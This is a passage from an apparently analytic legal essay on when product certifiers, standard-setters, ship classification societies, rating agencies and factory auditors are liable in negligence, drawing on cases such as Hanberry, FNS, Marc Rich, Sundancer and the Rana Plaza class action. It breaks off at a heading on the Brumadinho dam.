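Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed a buyer's claim over a seal of approval. A woman had slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor in shoes she bought that day. She sued Hearst, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had taken payment for the use of its seal on the shoes. She said that she had bought them because of the seal, and that Hearst had either not tested them or tested them carelessly. The court held that these facts, if true, amounted to negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that Hearst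 had in effect lent its reputation to the product to help sell it, so it owed buyers ordinary care in granting the seal. In 1965 Clark had looked for such a decision and found none.

Hearst pointed out that its seal promised only a replacement or a refund. The court answered that this could limit Hearst's liability under a contract, but not for negligence. It also rejected the argument that calling the shoes "good ones" was mere opinion, because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested party with special knowledge of the product.

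However, the court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. Hearst had at most claimed to have examined samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory. Under strict liability, it would have had to pay even if the design was good and a factory error had ruined a single pair of shoes. The judges thought only the businesses that make and supply a product should bear that risk. Their reasoning might not protect a certifier that claims to test every unit.

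*Hanberry* applies only to those who endorse a product. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a magazine that had merely printed an advertisement.

The most detailed ruling against a certifier concerns plastic drainpipes. The International Association of Plumbing and Mechanical Officials (IAPMO), a non-profit controlled by public officials, wrote a plumbing code and let manufacturers stamp its mark on pipe that met it. Nearly every public authority had adopted the code. Building inspectors would not accept pipe without the mark, so it could not be sold. IAPMO's director said withdrawing the mark "would be like a death penalty" for a manufacturer.

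In September 1984 an IAPMO memo called for an urgent inspection of the manufacturer Centaur, after allegations that it was using reprocessed plastic, which the code prohibited. An inspection in March 1985 found both reprocessed plastic and pipe with the wrong dimensions. In May IAPMO barred Centaur for 30 days from using the mark on pipe that had failed its tests, but that same month it renewed Centaur's listing for another year. Between May and July a plumbing firm bought Centaur pipe with the mark on it for a 384-unit apartment complex in Sacramento. The owners said the pipe deteriorated early and caused substantial damage. IAPMO delisted Centaur in November 1985 for not paying its inspection fees.

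In *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group, Inc.* (1994), the California Court of Appeal applied section 324A to IAPMO, which had undertaken to inspect manufacturers and delist those that broke the rules. One of its stated purposes was to protect consumers. If IAPMO was careless, bad pipe stayed on the market. Building officials had relied on its work, and it had arguably taken over their duty to check the pipe. The court therefore found support for all three of the section's alternative conditions, though one would have been enough.

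IAPMO argued that it could not have foreseen the harm because Centaur had promised to follow the code. The judges replied that a system of inspections and delisting exists because some manufacturers break such promises. The same reasoning counts against TÜV's argument that it was merely another victim of PIP.

IAPMO also warned that it would have to stop certifying products if it became liable, because it could not afford to guarantee everything on its list. The court answered that IAPMO had to do its own work with reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee, and that it could pass the expense on to manufacturers. The court required IAPMO to prove that certifiers could not afford this liability, but IAPMO produced no financial evidence and admitted that it had no substantial evidence about insurance. Because the argument failed for lack of proof, the ruling does not establish that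 certifiers can afford the liability.

### Claims that failed

Raymond Dekens spent more than 35 years repairing small appliances, some of which contained asbestos. When he died in 1999, he had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. His heirs sued UL, which had certified appliances of this kind as safe. UL replied that it tested them for fire, electric shock and accidents such as cuts from sharp edges, but had never tested for the medical risks of asbestos. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the California Court of Appeal ruled for UL without a trial.

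The judges followed the California Supreme Court's *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), under which a defendant can be liable only if it undertook the specific task it is accused of doing badly. That case was about silicone breast implants made by Dow Corning. One of its parent companies, Dow Chemical, had tested the toxicity of silicone years before the implants existed. It also had a right to inspect Dow Corning's factories and to reject products that used its trademark. The court held that Dow Chemical had not taken on responsibility for the safety of the implants, which it had never tested, through any of this.

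The Dekens family had some evidence for its claim. UL's standards allowed asbestos insulation in some microwave ovens, and its website described its work as testing for "public safety". In 1979 its representatives had told a congressional hearing that UL investigated listed products "for all foreseeable hazards". But they had also said that UL lacked medical expertise and used a disclaimer for hazards such as toxicity, and the court accepted this as the actual scope of UL's work.

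The ruling seems fair to UL, which could hardly have been careless in a test it never offered to do. It's harder on users, because a mark on a toaster does not show which hazards the certifier didn't test for. The judge, not a jury, decides what the certifier undertook to do, so a certifier with clear records of its tests can end a case like this early.

Patients have also failed to recover for distress without physical injury. Bexis, who blogs about product liability from the defendants' side, describes a man who used forged papers to practise as a doctor in the United States. The body that certifies foreign medical graduates had caught him twice before certifying him on his third attempt. A federal court in Pennsylvania at first let his former patients proceed against the certifier under section 324A, but in 2022 it held that they could not recover for distress caused only by learning something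 new about a past event. The French courts in the PIP case did compensate women for learning about the fraud.

### Certifiers and standard-setters

Standard-setters decide what limit a product must meet, and certifiers check whether the product meets it. Judges are often reluctant to let a jury reconsider a standard-setter's choice of limit, but they disagree about how far to protect standard-setters from liability.

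Two state courts disagreed about the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB) and its response to AIDS. In 1984 blood banks had no direct test for HIV. They could have tested for a hepatitis B antibody that was common among people at high risk of AIDS, but the AABB did not recommend this. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion that August. A jury found the AABB negligent and responsible for 30 per cent of his $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

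The New Jersey judges regarded the AABB as the governing body of an industry that largely regulated itself. The AABB inspected and accredited its members every year. The state accepted AABB inspection reports in place of its own when renewing licences, so a blood bank that failed an AABB inspection could lose the right to operate. The bank that supplied Snyder's blood had treated the AABB's standards as its "Bible", and its directors testified that they would have used a laboratory test if the AABB had recommended one. The court saw no reason to give the AABB the deference due to a public agency, since it answered to its members and not to the public. One judge dissented, arguing that the AABB did the work of a regulator and should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith.

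In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal rejected a very similar claim by a child who had contracted HIV from a transfusion in December 1984. The majority distinguished *FNS* because the claim concerned the AABB's advice, and nobody alleged that it had inspected a blood bank badly. Experts had disagreed about that advice at the time. One witness estimated that the hepatitis test might have prevented about 21 per cent of cases. Others had feared that it would attract high-risk donors who wanted to find out whether they were infected. No federal agency had recommended the test by December 1984.

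The majority thought that liability for taking the wrong side in a scientific debate would lead associations to avoid setting standards or to rush them. It criticised the New Jersey court for judging the AABB with hindsight.

The law firm Reed Smith (2000) observed that the Californian majority sidestepped section 324A and instead weighed general policy factors such as foreseeability. One member of the California Court of Appeal panel did apply the section, and concluded that the AABB should owe patients a duty unless public policy required an exception. *FNS* had also started from a presumption of duty, so the majority's method made it much easier for the AABB to win.

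Bexis attributes the New Jersey result to the AABB's unusual powers in that state. That can only be part of the explanation, because California had also written the AABB's standards into its rules for blood banks. The evidence on causation also differed. The Californian child could not show that any of the measures he proposed would have excluded the infected donor. His blood bank also did not always follow the AABB's advice, since it already let patients choose their own donors when the association advised against it.

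The swimming-pool cases are harder to reconcile with the idea that liability follows control. *Damned for Their Judgment* (Heidt 2010) describes how the National Spa and Pool Institute suggested minimum dimensions for pools with diving boards but did not check whether builders followed them or penalise those that ignored them. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington State court nevertheless upheld an $11 million award to a pool user, of which the institute's share was $6.6 million. The institute filed for bankruptcy, and by autumn 2002 it faced more than $50 million in tort damages.

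New York courts had reached the opposite result in *Howard v. Poseidon Pools* (1986), where a trade association was not liable because it had no duty or authority to control the manufacturers. The institute should have won in Washington under that reasoning.

Heidt objects to *Meneely* because every pool standard involves a trade-off. A deeper pool is safer for divers but increases the risk of drowning, and an expert testified that a pool would have to be more than 22 feet deep to eliminate the risk to divers. The jury sees the injured diver but not the swimmers whom the shallower design protected. Another jury could condemn the institute for recommending too much depth. Heidt accepts that American juries already second-guess manufacturers' designs in this way, and he considers that a problem too. But he argues that volunteers who only suggest standards deserve a qualified privilege against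 such claims.

His argument is much weaker as a defence of certifiers. A jury deciding whether IAPMO should have renewed Centaur's listing doesn't have to work out how thick a drainpipe should be, because the code already specifies this.

Most courts seem to side with the standard-setters. In *DeLong v. American Home Furnishings Alliance* (2020), a claimant sued a trade association and the standards body ASTM over a voluntary safety standard for furniture after a piece tipped over and killed someone. A federal court applying Florida law held that neither organisation owed a duty to the furniture's users, and that section 324A could not create a broad duty to the public. Bexis lists more than a dozen similar rulings and treats the blood-bank cases as rare exceptions, but leaves out the pool verdicts.

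### When the maker truthfully says that its product is certified

American courts have generally refused to hold manufacturers liable for advertising a certificate that the certifier issued by mistake. Salvatore Badalamenti bought an alarm system whose packaging described it as "UL Listed". UL had listed the alarm, but it did not meet UL's standards. He sued the manufacturers but not UL.

Heck (2024), in *NJ District Court Issues Warning to Product Manufacturers Advertising Regulatory Approval*, reports that a federal court in New Jersey dismissed a plaintiff's claims for fraud, negligent misrepresentation, breach of express warranty and violation of consumer-protection statutes because the words on the packaging were true. Courts in California, Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, New York and Texas had reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning. The New Jersey judge added that holding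 companies liable for UL's errors would give them a reason to interfere in its work, and that the state depends on UL's independence.

The judge suggested that the result might be different if a company had deceived UL or colluded with it, or if it knew or should have known that its product would fail. A maker like PIP could therefore not count on this defence. According to Heck, the manufacturers would also have been in trouble if the packaging had said that the alarm complied with UL's standards.

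A maker may also escape liability when the certifier's standards are too low. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc* (2021), the California Court of Appeal quoted a judge's remark that the claimant had found no case holding a producer liable for misrepresentation because the outside standards it met were lax. The judge pointed her instead to *Hanberry*, which allows a claim against the endorser but involved a physically injured buyer.

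The rule is not a great obstacle for someone the product has injured. She can still sue the maker for a defective product without having to prove a false statement, and if the maker is bankrupt, she can try suing the certifier. Badalamenti was worse off. The manufacturers had told him the truth, and he could not have used section 324A against UL because the alarm had not caused any physical harm. The court left open whether a buyer like him could claim for breach of an implied warranty or for unjust enrichment.

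### What predicts the outcome

| Case | What the defendant did | Its power over the product or supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hempstead* (1967) | Tested and listed extinguishers | Could make the maker remove its label | Claim could go to trial |
| *Hanberry* (1969) | Granted a seal of approval | Could refuse the seal | Negligence claim allowed, strict liability rejected |
| *Howard* (1986) | Trade association in a pool case | No authority over manufacturers | Not liable |
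| *FNS* (1994) | Tested pipe and inspected factories | Could make pipe unsaleable | Claim could go to trial |
| *Snyder* (1996) | Set standards, inspected and accredited blood banks | Failing a bank could cost it its licence | Liable for $405,000 |
| *Artiglio* (1998) | Tested silicone before the implants existed | Could inspect the maker and reject products using its trademark | Not liable |
| *N.N.V.* (1999) | Advised on screening donors | Accredited blood banks, but nobody challenged that work | Not liable |
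| *Meneely* (2000) | Suggested pool dimensions | None | Liable for $6.6 million |
| *Dekens* (2003) | Tested appliances for fire, shock and cuts | Could withhold its mark | Not liable for asbestos |
| *DeLong* (2020) | Issued voluntary furniture standards | None | Not liable |

A certifier is most exposed to liability when the injury came from a hazard it had agreed to check. UL had to face trial over an exploding fire extinguisher but not over asbestos, although it ran much the same kind of testing programme in both cases.

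Courts also give great weight to a certifier's power to inspect products and withdraw its mark, partly because that power makes causation easier to prove. If nobody can sell pipe without IAPMO's mark, then bad pipe reaches a building only because IAPMO left the mark on it. Causation is much harder to prove for a voluntary standard that the manufacturer could have ignored. But the power is not enough if the defendant never undertook to use it for the victim's safety, as Dow Chemical's win in *Artiglio* shows. The defendant in *Meneely* lost even though it had no such power, but few courts have followed that approach.

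A claim against a certifier is stronger when public officials relied on the certifier, as they did in the cases about extinguishers, pipe and blood. It is also stronger when the certifier had a specific warning. IAPMO, for example, knew about the reprocessed plastic before it renewed Centaur's listing. Under the European *Schmitt* ruling, that knowledge would have obliged a notified body to investigate.

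These factors are better at predicting whether a claim will survive than whether the victim will be paid. The courts in *Hempstead*, *Hanberry* and *FNS* ruled before trial and assumed the alleged carelessness had occurred. The two defendants in the table that had to pay damages, the AABB and the pool institute, lost because of what they had recommended, not because of a careless inspection.

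## Which legal shields protect certifiers from large claims?

Certifiers have defeated very large claims over lost money, cargo and ships by arguing that the liability would be unlimited, unfair to them or far out of proportion to their fee. Some have been immune because they were working for a government. Most of these defences are much weaker against claims for physical injury. Government immunity is the main exception, because it doesn't depend on the kind of harm.

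### Unlimited liability for financial loss

The fear of unlimited liability goes back to *Ultramares*, a New York case about accountants. In early 1924, Touche, Niven & Co. audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended on borrowed money. The auditors certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. But Stern was insolvent. An employee had entered $706,843.07 of invented sales in the ledger, and the auditors apparently never checked the seventeen supporting invoices, which looked suspicious at a glance. A finance company called Ultramares relied on the certificate and lent Stern money. After Stern went bankrupt, a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 against the auditors for negligence.

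In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, New York's highest court threw out the award. Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) agreed that a jury could find the audit careless. But if auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who might rely on a balance sheet, he reasoned, one blunder could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He warned that such a duty would also make lawyers who vouch for a bond issue liable to every investor, and companies that insure land titles liable to bidders at an auction who had never paid them a premium.

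Cardozo also objected that a duty to lenders would change the auditor's job. An explanation that satisfies an auditor working only for the client might not satisfy one who also has a duty to be suspicious of the client. But for product certifiers, this change is arguably the main benefit of liability, since users need an inspector who is willing to distrust the maker.

The ruling does not protect an auditor who is dishonest, or so careless that it cannot have believed its own certificate. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and a jury might conclude that nobody had checked. Cardozo therefore ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. The auditors said they had tested a sample of about 200 invoices. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for ordinary entries, but not for a huge one that a client's employee had added by hand after the auditor finished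 the page. TÜV's sampling argument in the PIP case had the same weakness.

Courts have allowed some claims for financial loss when the defendant knew what sort of person would rely on its work. Clark describes a California case in which soil engineers failed to report unstable peat, which made a sewer much more expensive to build. The contractor could recover from the engineers because they had tested the soil for the bidders, even though they had not known who would win the contract. A federal appeals court rejected a very similar claim against another engineering firm. In 1990, a Hamburg court applied the German doctrine of contracts that protect third parties to a ship certifier, according to Glinski and Rott.

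In *Ultramares*, Cardozo distinguished auditors, who release only words, from manufacturers, who release a physical force. A product certifier also produces only words, but its certificate can lead people to use a dangerous machine. Courts held certifiers liable for the resulting injuries long before *Ultramares*. Clark cites an 1890 New Jersey case in which an injured outsider recovered damages from an insurance company that had carelessly inspected boilers and certified the maximum load for the safety valve.

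### Fairness and the certifier's public role

Private certifiers called classification societies inspect merchant ships. An owner can hardly insure a ship or hire it out without a society's approval, known as its class. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying lead and zinc from South America, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. The US Coast Guard persuaded the owners to call in their classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) of Japan. NKK's surveyor recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have meant unloading the cargo. After the owners objected, he let the ship sail with only temporary repairs. The welding cracked the next day. The ship sank a week after leaving port, with cargo worth more than $6 million.

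The shipowners settled with the cargo owners for about $500,000, the most they could have had to pay, because international rules cap a shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage. The cargo owners sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. To test the legal question, both sides agreed to assume that the surveyor had been careless and that his carelessness had foreseeably caused the loss. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords still ruled against the cargo owners by four votes to one.

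Lord Steyn, who gave the majority's reasons, began with how international trade divides the risk. Cargo owners insure their goods, and shipowners insure a liability that the rules limit. If cargo owners could recover the rest of their losses from classification societies, he expected the societies to demand indemnities or higher fees from shipowners, who would then be paying more than the rules intended. He also stressed that NKK, which carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, was a non-profit body working for safety at sea. He feared that lawsuits would make societies defensive, or unwilling to survey the ships that most needed an independent examination.

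Lord Lloyd dissented. A ship repairer who leaves a cover loose is liable for damage to the cargo without any cap, and Lord Lloyd saw no reason to excuse a surveyor who carelessly tells the repairer that four bolts will do instead of six. He pointed out that the judges had no evidence about what insurance would cost the societies or who would pay for it. An NKK executive doubted that the society could survive such claims, but Lord Lloyd was sceptical and suspected that many people in shipping would welcome liability because they were worried about the growing number of sub-standard societies.

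Lord Lloyd had the better argument about insurance. Lord Steyn relied on an unproven prediction, much like the one the California court rejected in the drainpipe case. His point about dividing the risk is stronger, but it depends on international rules about cargo, and most certified products have no comparable rules.

Lord Steyn observed that states would have to do the work of classification societies such as NKK if the societies did not, and he treated this as a reason to protect them from liability. His argument could apply to many other certifiers, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the same fact about TÜV as a reason for liability.

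Three years after *Marc Rich*, the English Court of Appeal declined to extend that ruling's protection to people who certify aircraft. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured when a light aircraft crashed. An inspector for the Popular Flying Association had certified the aircraft as fit to fly, although its propeller did not match its gearbox. The court held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care.

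The two cases have a lot in common. Neither certifier had built or operated the craft. Each had the power in practice to keep it from leaving, and each allegedly made a careless decision that exposed other people to a danger it had not created. The main differences are these:

| | *Marc Rich* | *Perrett* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of cargo | Injury to a passenger |
| Source of the certifier's power | Commercial pressure to keep the ship in class | A legal ban on flying without a certificate |
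| Statutory role | None in this survey | Powers delegated by the aviation regulator |
| Effect on other arrangements | Would have upset the rules on cargo | Court saw no reason to depart from settled law |

*The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, a note on *Perrett* in a maritime law journal, calls the kind of harm the crucial consideration because it is "more important to protect health than wealth". Lord Justice Hobhouse thought *Marc Rich* was irrelevant to personal injury. In his view, an injured passenger's claim falls within a category that the law settled long ago, so a judge should not reopen it by asking whether liability would be fair in the particular case.

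The inspector's statutory role also supported the court's decision. NKK had statutory functions too, but it was not exercising one when its surveyor let the *Nicholas H* sail. *Perrett* therefore doesn't settle whether a certifier would be liable if a wholly voluntary certificate led to an injury, although Hobhouse's reasoning would favour the victim.

The loss of the cargo was physical damage to property rather than pure economic loss, so the fairness defence protects English certifiers against some claims that would have a good chance in the United States, such as the one over the Sacramento drainpipes.

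English law also protects official inspectors who are too strict. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), a safety inspector carelessly made excessive demands of a bungee jump's operators. The Court of Appeal held that he owed his duty to the public, not to the operators. A private certifier has no such protection when a client sues for breach of contract, which was one of the German judges' concerns in the TÜV case.

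### Small fees and contract terms

The cruise ship *Sundancer* hit an underwater rock off British Columbia on 29 June 1984. It could survive the flooding of any two of its thirteen watertight compartments, and at first only two flooded. But water spread through two holes in a bulkhead and through waste-water pipes that had no valves, and the ship sank at a nearby pier. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, had certified it less than two weeks earlier without reporting either fault. The owners sued ABS for $264 million, more than 3,000 times the $85,000 it had charged.

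A federal appeals court in New York ruled for ABS in *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping*. Judge Pratt (1993), who wrote the opinion, thought the gap between the fee and the claim was strong evidence that the parties had not meant ABS to bear such a risk. He added that the classification industry "could not continue to exist under such terms". His argument has some force, because the claim was more than twice ABS's 1990 revenue, which Lord Lloyd put at $122 million in the House of Lords.

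The argument is partly circular, though. Certifiers can charge low fees because courts rarely make them pay damages, and they would presumably charge more if that changed. The argument is also an inference about what the two parties to a contract intended, and a passenger is not a party to that contract.

The fee may not have been the main reason for the decision. A dissenting judge in *International Ore and Fertilizer Corp v SGS Control Services Inc* (1994) read *Sundance* as a case about causation. On that reading, the owners lost because they had not shown that the classification certificate caused them any damage, and the fee was an additional ground.

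A certifier can reduce this uncertainty by capping damages in its contract. The cap may bind the client who signed the contract, but an injured third party never agreed to it. The contract can also affect where a client may sue. FreightWaves' *Arbitrate or litigate?* describes a shipowner who sued ABS in Greece for $9,015,500 over a survey. ABS replied that the dispute belonged in arbitration in New York.

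A cap set by legislation can bind everyone. Shipowners have one, but the classification society in *Marc Rich* did not, and Lord Steyn counted this as a reason not to hold it liable. Lord Lloyd thought the legislature should deal with the lack of a cap if it was a problem. He gave the example of salvage companies, which rescue ships in distress. The House of Lords had held that they were liable for their employees' negligence and could not use the shipowners' cap, and four years later, in 1976, new rules extended the cap to them. Imposing liability first and capping it later preserves some compensation for victims, whereas denying a duty of care leaves them with none from the certifier.

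### Immunity for work done for a government

ABS also had a defence under Bahamian law in the *Sundancer* case. The ship flew the Bahamian flag, and ABS had issued its international safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamian government. A Bahamian statute gave people authorised under the country's shipping law immunity from suit for anything they did under that law in good faith. The owners argued that American law should apply, but Pratt pointed out that they had chosen the Bahamian flag for their own convenience. He also held that a "person" under the statute could be a company, since it would be odd to protect individual surveyors but not the society that employed them.

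The immunity did not cover the classification certificate, which the owners needed for private purposes such as insurance. The holes in the bulkhead broke both the international safety rules and ABS's own rules, so ABS was immune for missing them when it acted for the government but not when it classified the ship. The missing valves broke only the international rules, so the owners needed another basis for liability for those.

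Governments deal with the mistakes of private inspectors in different ways. The Bahamian statute blocks the claim against the certifier. Germany makes the state pay for careless car inspections. In Britain, the victim of a careless aircraft inspection can sue the inspector, whom the Civil Aviation Authority then reimburses, as Glinski and Rott explain. The German and British arrangements protect inspectors while still compensating victims. However, an inspector who never pays has less financial reason to be careful, unless the state disciplines inspectors in some other way.

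### Claims that require more than negligence

In November 2002 the oil tanker *Prestige* sank off north-western Spain after spilling millions of gallons of oil. Spain sued ABS, which had classified the tanker as fit to carry fuel. The Southern District of New York's *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (2010) records that Spain sought more than $1 billion and alleged that ABS had been reckless, a more serious fault than negligence. The trial court ruled that ABS owed Spain no duty in tort.

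On appeal, the Second Circuit also ruled for ABS, but for a narrower reason. In *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the court assumed, without deciding, that a classification society can owe such a duty, and found that Spain did not have enough evidence of recklessness to justify a trial. The ruling spared ABS a billion-dollar claim and, according to gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in 'Prestige' Liability Suit*, ended a legal battle of nearly ten years. Because the court left the question of duty open, a coastal state with better evidence could still bring a similar claim against a classification society.

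Credit-rating agencies also benefit from rules that require claimants to prove more than negligence. A rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, so a default by a borrower with an excellent rating doesn't show that the rating was careless, whereas a test can show whether a boiler holds a given pressure. Calling a statement an opinion is not a complete defence, however. Cardozo wrote that an expert's opinion can be fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the expert cannot genuinely have believed it. The defence also failed in the *Good Housekeeping* case, though the claimant there had been physically injured.

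Article 35a of the European Union's rating regulation gives investors a specific right to sue rating agencies. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, notes that it covers only intentional or grossly negligent misconduct, so an ordinary mistake is not enough. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reduced what investors have to allege when they sue an agency for securities fraud, but she adds that this has had limited effect in practice.

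German courts have been reluctant to hold rating agencies liable for ordinary negligence, for much the same reason as Cardozo. In a 2017 case, a Düsseldorf court pointed to the potentially unlimited number of claimants, whom an agency could not foresee. Glinski and Rott find the arguments against this position convincing. The worry seems weaker when an agency rates a single bond issue, because the size of the issue gives some idea of how much investors could lose.

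### Claims for physical injury

Even the *Nicholas H* case might have ended differently if sailors had drowned. Lord Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives depended on his decision. NKK's lawyer was inclined to agree but did not formally concede the point. NKK might therefore have had to compensate injured sailors for the same mistake that left the cargo owners with $5.7 million in losses they could not recover.

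Contract terms are also a poor defence against injured people. Lord Lloyd cited *Adler v. Dickson* (1955), in which a passenger was hurt while boarding a ship. Her ticket excluded all of the shipping company's liability, so she sued the master and the boatswain. The Court of Appeal held that she could recover from them because they had been negligent themselves and the exclusion did not protect them. A certifier that relies on its contract with the maker has an even weaker defence, because the victim never signed that contract.

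The trial judge in the *Sundancer* case also treated injuries differently from the loss of the ship. He held that the owners could not recover in tort for the ship, but he would have let them pursue ABS for what they had paid to injured people if ABS had not been immune.

A lack of insurance does not prevent liability for injury either, but it can leave the defendant unable to pay a successful claimant. The boxer Michael Watson suffered brain damage in a 1991 fight held under the rules of the British Boxing Board of Control. The board argued that it was purely a regulator and did not organise fights or arrange medical help, but it lost its appeal. Insurance Times reported that Watson was claiming around £1 million, and that the board was not insured for such risks and had gone into receivership after the original verdict.

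Some defences can succeed even when someone has been physically injured. A certifier can argue that it never undertook to look for the hazard, as Underwriters Laboratories did successfully over asbestos. English judges have also rejected claims based on work that was not meant to assure anyone of safety. In 2006 the House of Lords found that a British research council that had studied a water supply owed no duty to a man who said arsenic in the water had poisoned him. The council had argued that its report was only preliminary.

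Public inspectors may have more protection than private ones. In a Scottish case, a woman fell down a stairway leading to a supermarket and blamed the local authority for a careless inspection. The judge held that the authority owed her no duty of care. *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities* criticises this decision, arguing that such rulings defeat both purposes of negligence law, which are to compensate victims and to deter carelessness.

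Immunity under a statute like the Bahamian one is harder to overcome, because it covers anything the certifier did in good faith, whatever the harm. Pratt could reasonably hold the *Sundancer*'s owners to the law of the flag they had chosen, but the passengers had no say in that choice, and few would have known that the flag could determine whether they could sue the ship's inspector.

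## Are auditors liable when they certify a factory, farm or dam?

An auditor of a factory, farm or dam can owe a duty of care to the people in danger there, but courts have limited that duty to the hazards the auditor agreed to check. Few victims get a ruling on whether the audit was careless. Four disasters between 2011 and 2019 killed almost 1,700 people after private auditors had inspected the sites. By early December 2026, no auditor had been found negligent in the main legal claims over these disasters.

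Most of these auditors vouched for an organisation and how it managed safety, not for a product they had tested. Auditing an AI developer's safety framework is similar work. Verbruggen (2022), in *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains*, explains that retailers and brands usually require their suppliers to have such audits, and the suppliers pay for them. Several of the leading firms, including Bureau Veritas of France and RINA of Italy, started out inspecting ships. GLOBALGAP, a private food-safety scheme for farms, alone now has more than 200,000 certified producers in over 135 countries.

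### The Ali Enterprises fire

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed 260 workers. Weeks earlier, RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers child labour, pay, working hours, and health and safety. Local subcontractors did the audit. Locked emergency exits reportedly trapped many workers. Verbruggen points out that the locked exits violated the standard, which gives staff the right to leave in imminent serious danger without asking permission.

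The certificate therefore covered the hazard that killed people, so RINA could not easily argue that it wasn't responsible for checking fire safety. But an association of victims took its complaint to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office cannot award damages, so its final statement, issued in 2020, could not settle whether RINA was legally liable.

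RINA could have argued in court that a manager can unlock a door for an audit and lock it again the next day, though an auditor has little excuse for overlooking an exit that was never built. The claimants might also have struggled to prove causation, because SA8000 is voluntary and the factory could have stayed open without the certificate unless its customers insisted on one.

### Rana Plaza

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,130 people and injuring 2,520. The Canadian retailer Loblaws had bought clothes indirectly from factories there. *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* (Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff, 2017) describes the auditor's work as two limited social audits of one factory. The writers' law firm represented the auditor, Bureau Veritas. A social audit checks how a supplier treats its workers. According to BHR Law's *Das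 v George Weston*, Loblaws chose a "basic social audit" in both 2011 and 2012, which covered some aspects of workplace safety but not the strength of the building.

Four Bangladeshis sued Loblaws and the auditor Bureau Veritas in Ontario in April 2015 on behalf of all the victims of the Rana Plaza collapse. Their two main allegations against Bureau Veritas were that it had inspected carelessly and that it had failed to advise Loblaws to include the building's structure in the audit, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Loblaws & Bureau Veritas class action lawsuit (re Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh)*. An Ontario judge dismissed the case in 2017, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2018. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal in 2019, according to vLex's *Das v. George Weston Limited* (2018).

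Bureau Veritas conceded that it would have owed the supplier's employees a duty of care if it had carelessly audited something within its contract and they had been injured as a result. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the Court of Appeal also acknowledged that the defendants could owe duties to third parties, but only within what they had undertaken to do. Bureau Veritas had not undertaken to examine the structure. Underwriters Laboratories had won the American asbestos case for much the same reason.

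The allegation about advice went further, because it would require an auditor to warn a client that it was buying the wrong audit. The court found no precedent for a duty to act outside a limited contract. This is hard on the workers, who had no say in what the audit covered, but Bureau Veritas was not obviously better placed than anyone else to know that a clothing factory needed a structural engineer.

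TÜV Rheinland's Indian subsidiary had also audited a factory in the building. A complaint against the subsidiary went to the German counterpart of the Italian office, which concluded in 2018 that structural safety was outside the scope of that audit too.

Bureau Veritas also had a defence based on time, because Loblaws had ended its contract in early 2013 and hired another auditor. The Canadian courts held that a duty would not last long after a contract ended. Verbruggen suggests that how long the duty lasts should depend on the hazard and on how long the certificate is valid. A building without sprinklers will probably still have none a year later, so an auditor who failed to report this might remain liable. But a hazard from a new product design may not have existed when the auditor visited.

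The trial judge, Justice Perell, also doubted that the workers had relied on the audits, since many of them could not read Bangla or English. Verbruggen objects that English law, which the Canadian courts used as a guide, does not require the victim to have known about the inspector. He is probably right, and Perell's approach would give the least protection to the least educated workers. Verbruggen prefers Justice Feldman's reasoning in the Court of Appeal that nobody could rely on Bureau Veritas for structural safety because it had never taken on that job.

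The case ended before trial, so no court examined whether Bureau Veritas had been careful in the audits it did agree to perform.

### Jensen Farms

Courts have been more willing to accept that food auditors owe a duty to the people who eat the food. In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that made 147 people seriously ill and killed 33. PrimusLabs had given the farm a food-safety certificate based on a subcontractor's audit. Distributors and retailers would not do business with the farm without a certificate.

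Victims claimed more than $50 million from PrimusLabs and other defendants. Several state courts accepted that PrimusLabs owed the victims a duty of care, but it settled the lawsuits before trial, so the cases produced no ruling on what a careful farm inspection has to include.

Verbruggen attributes the difference between food audits and social audits to their purpose. A food auditor knows that the audit is meant to protect whoever eats the food. A social audit covers so many subjects that people may think it covers every danger in the workplace when it does not. The explanation is plausible, but the Jensen Farms decisions do little to confirm his analysis of English law, because the courts applied American law, which has its own rule on negligent undertaking.

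### The Brumadinho dam

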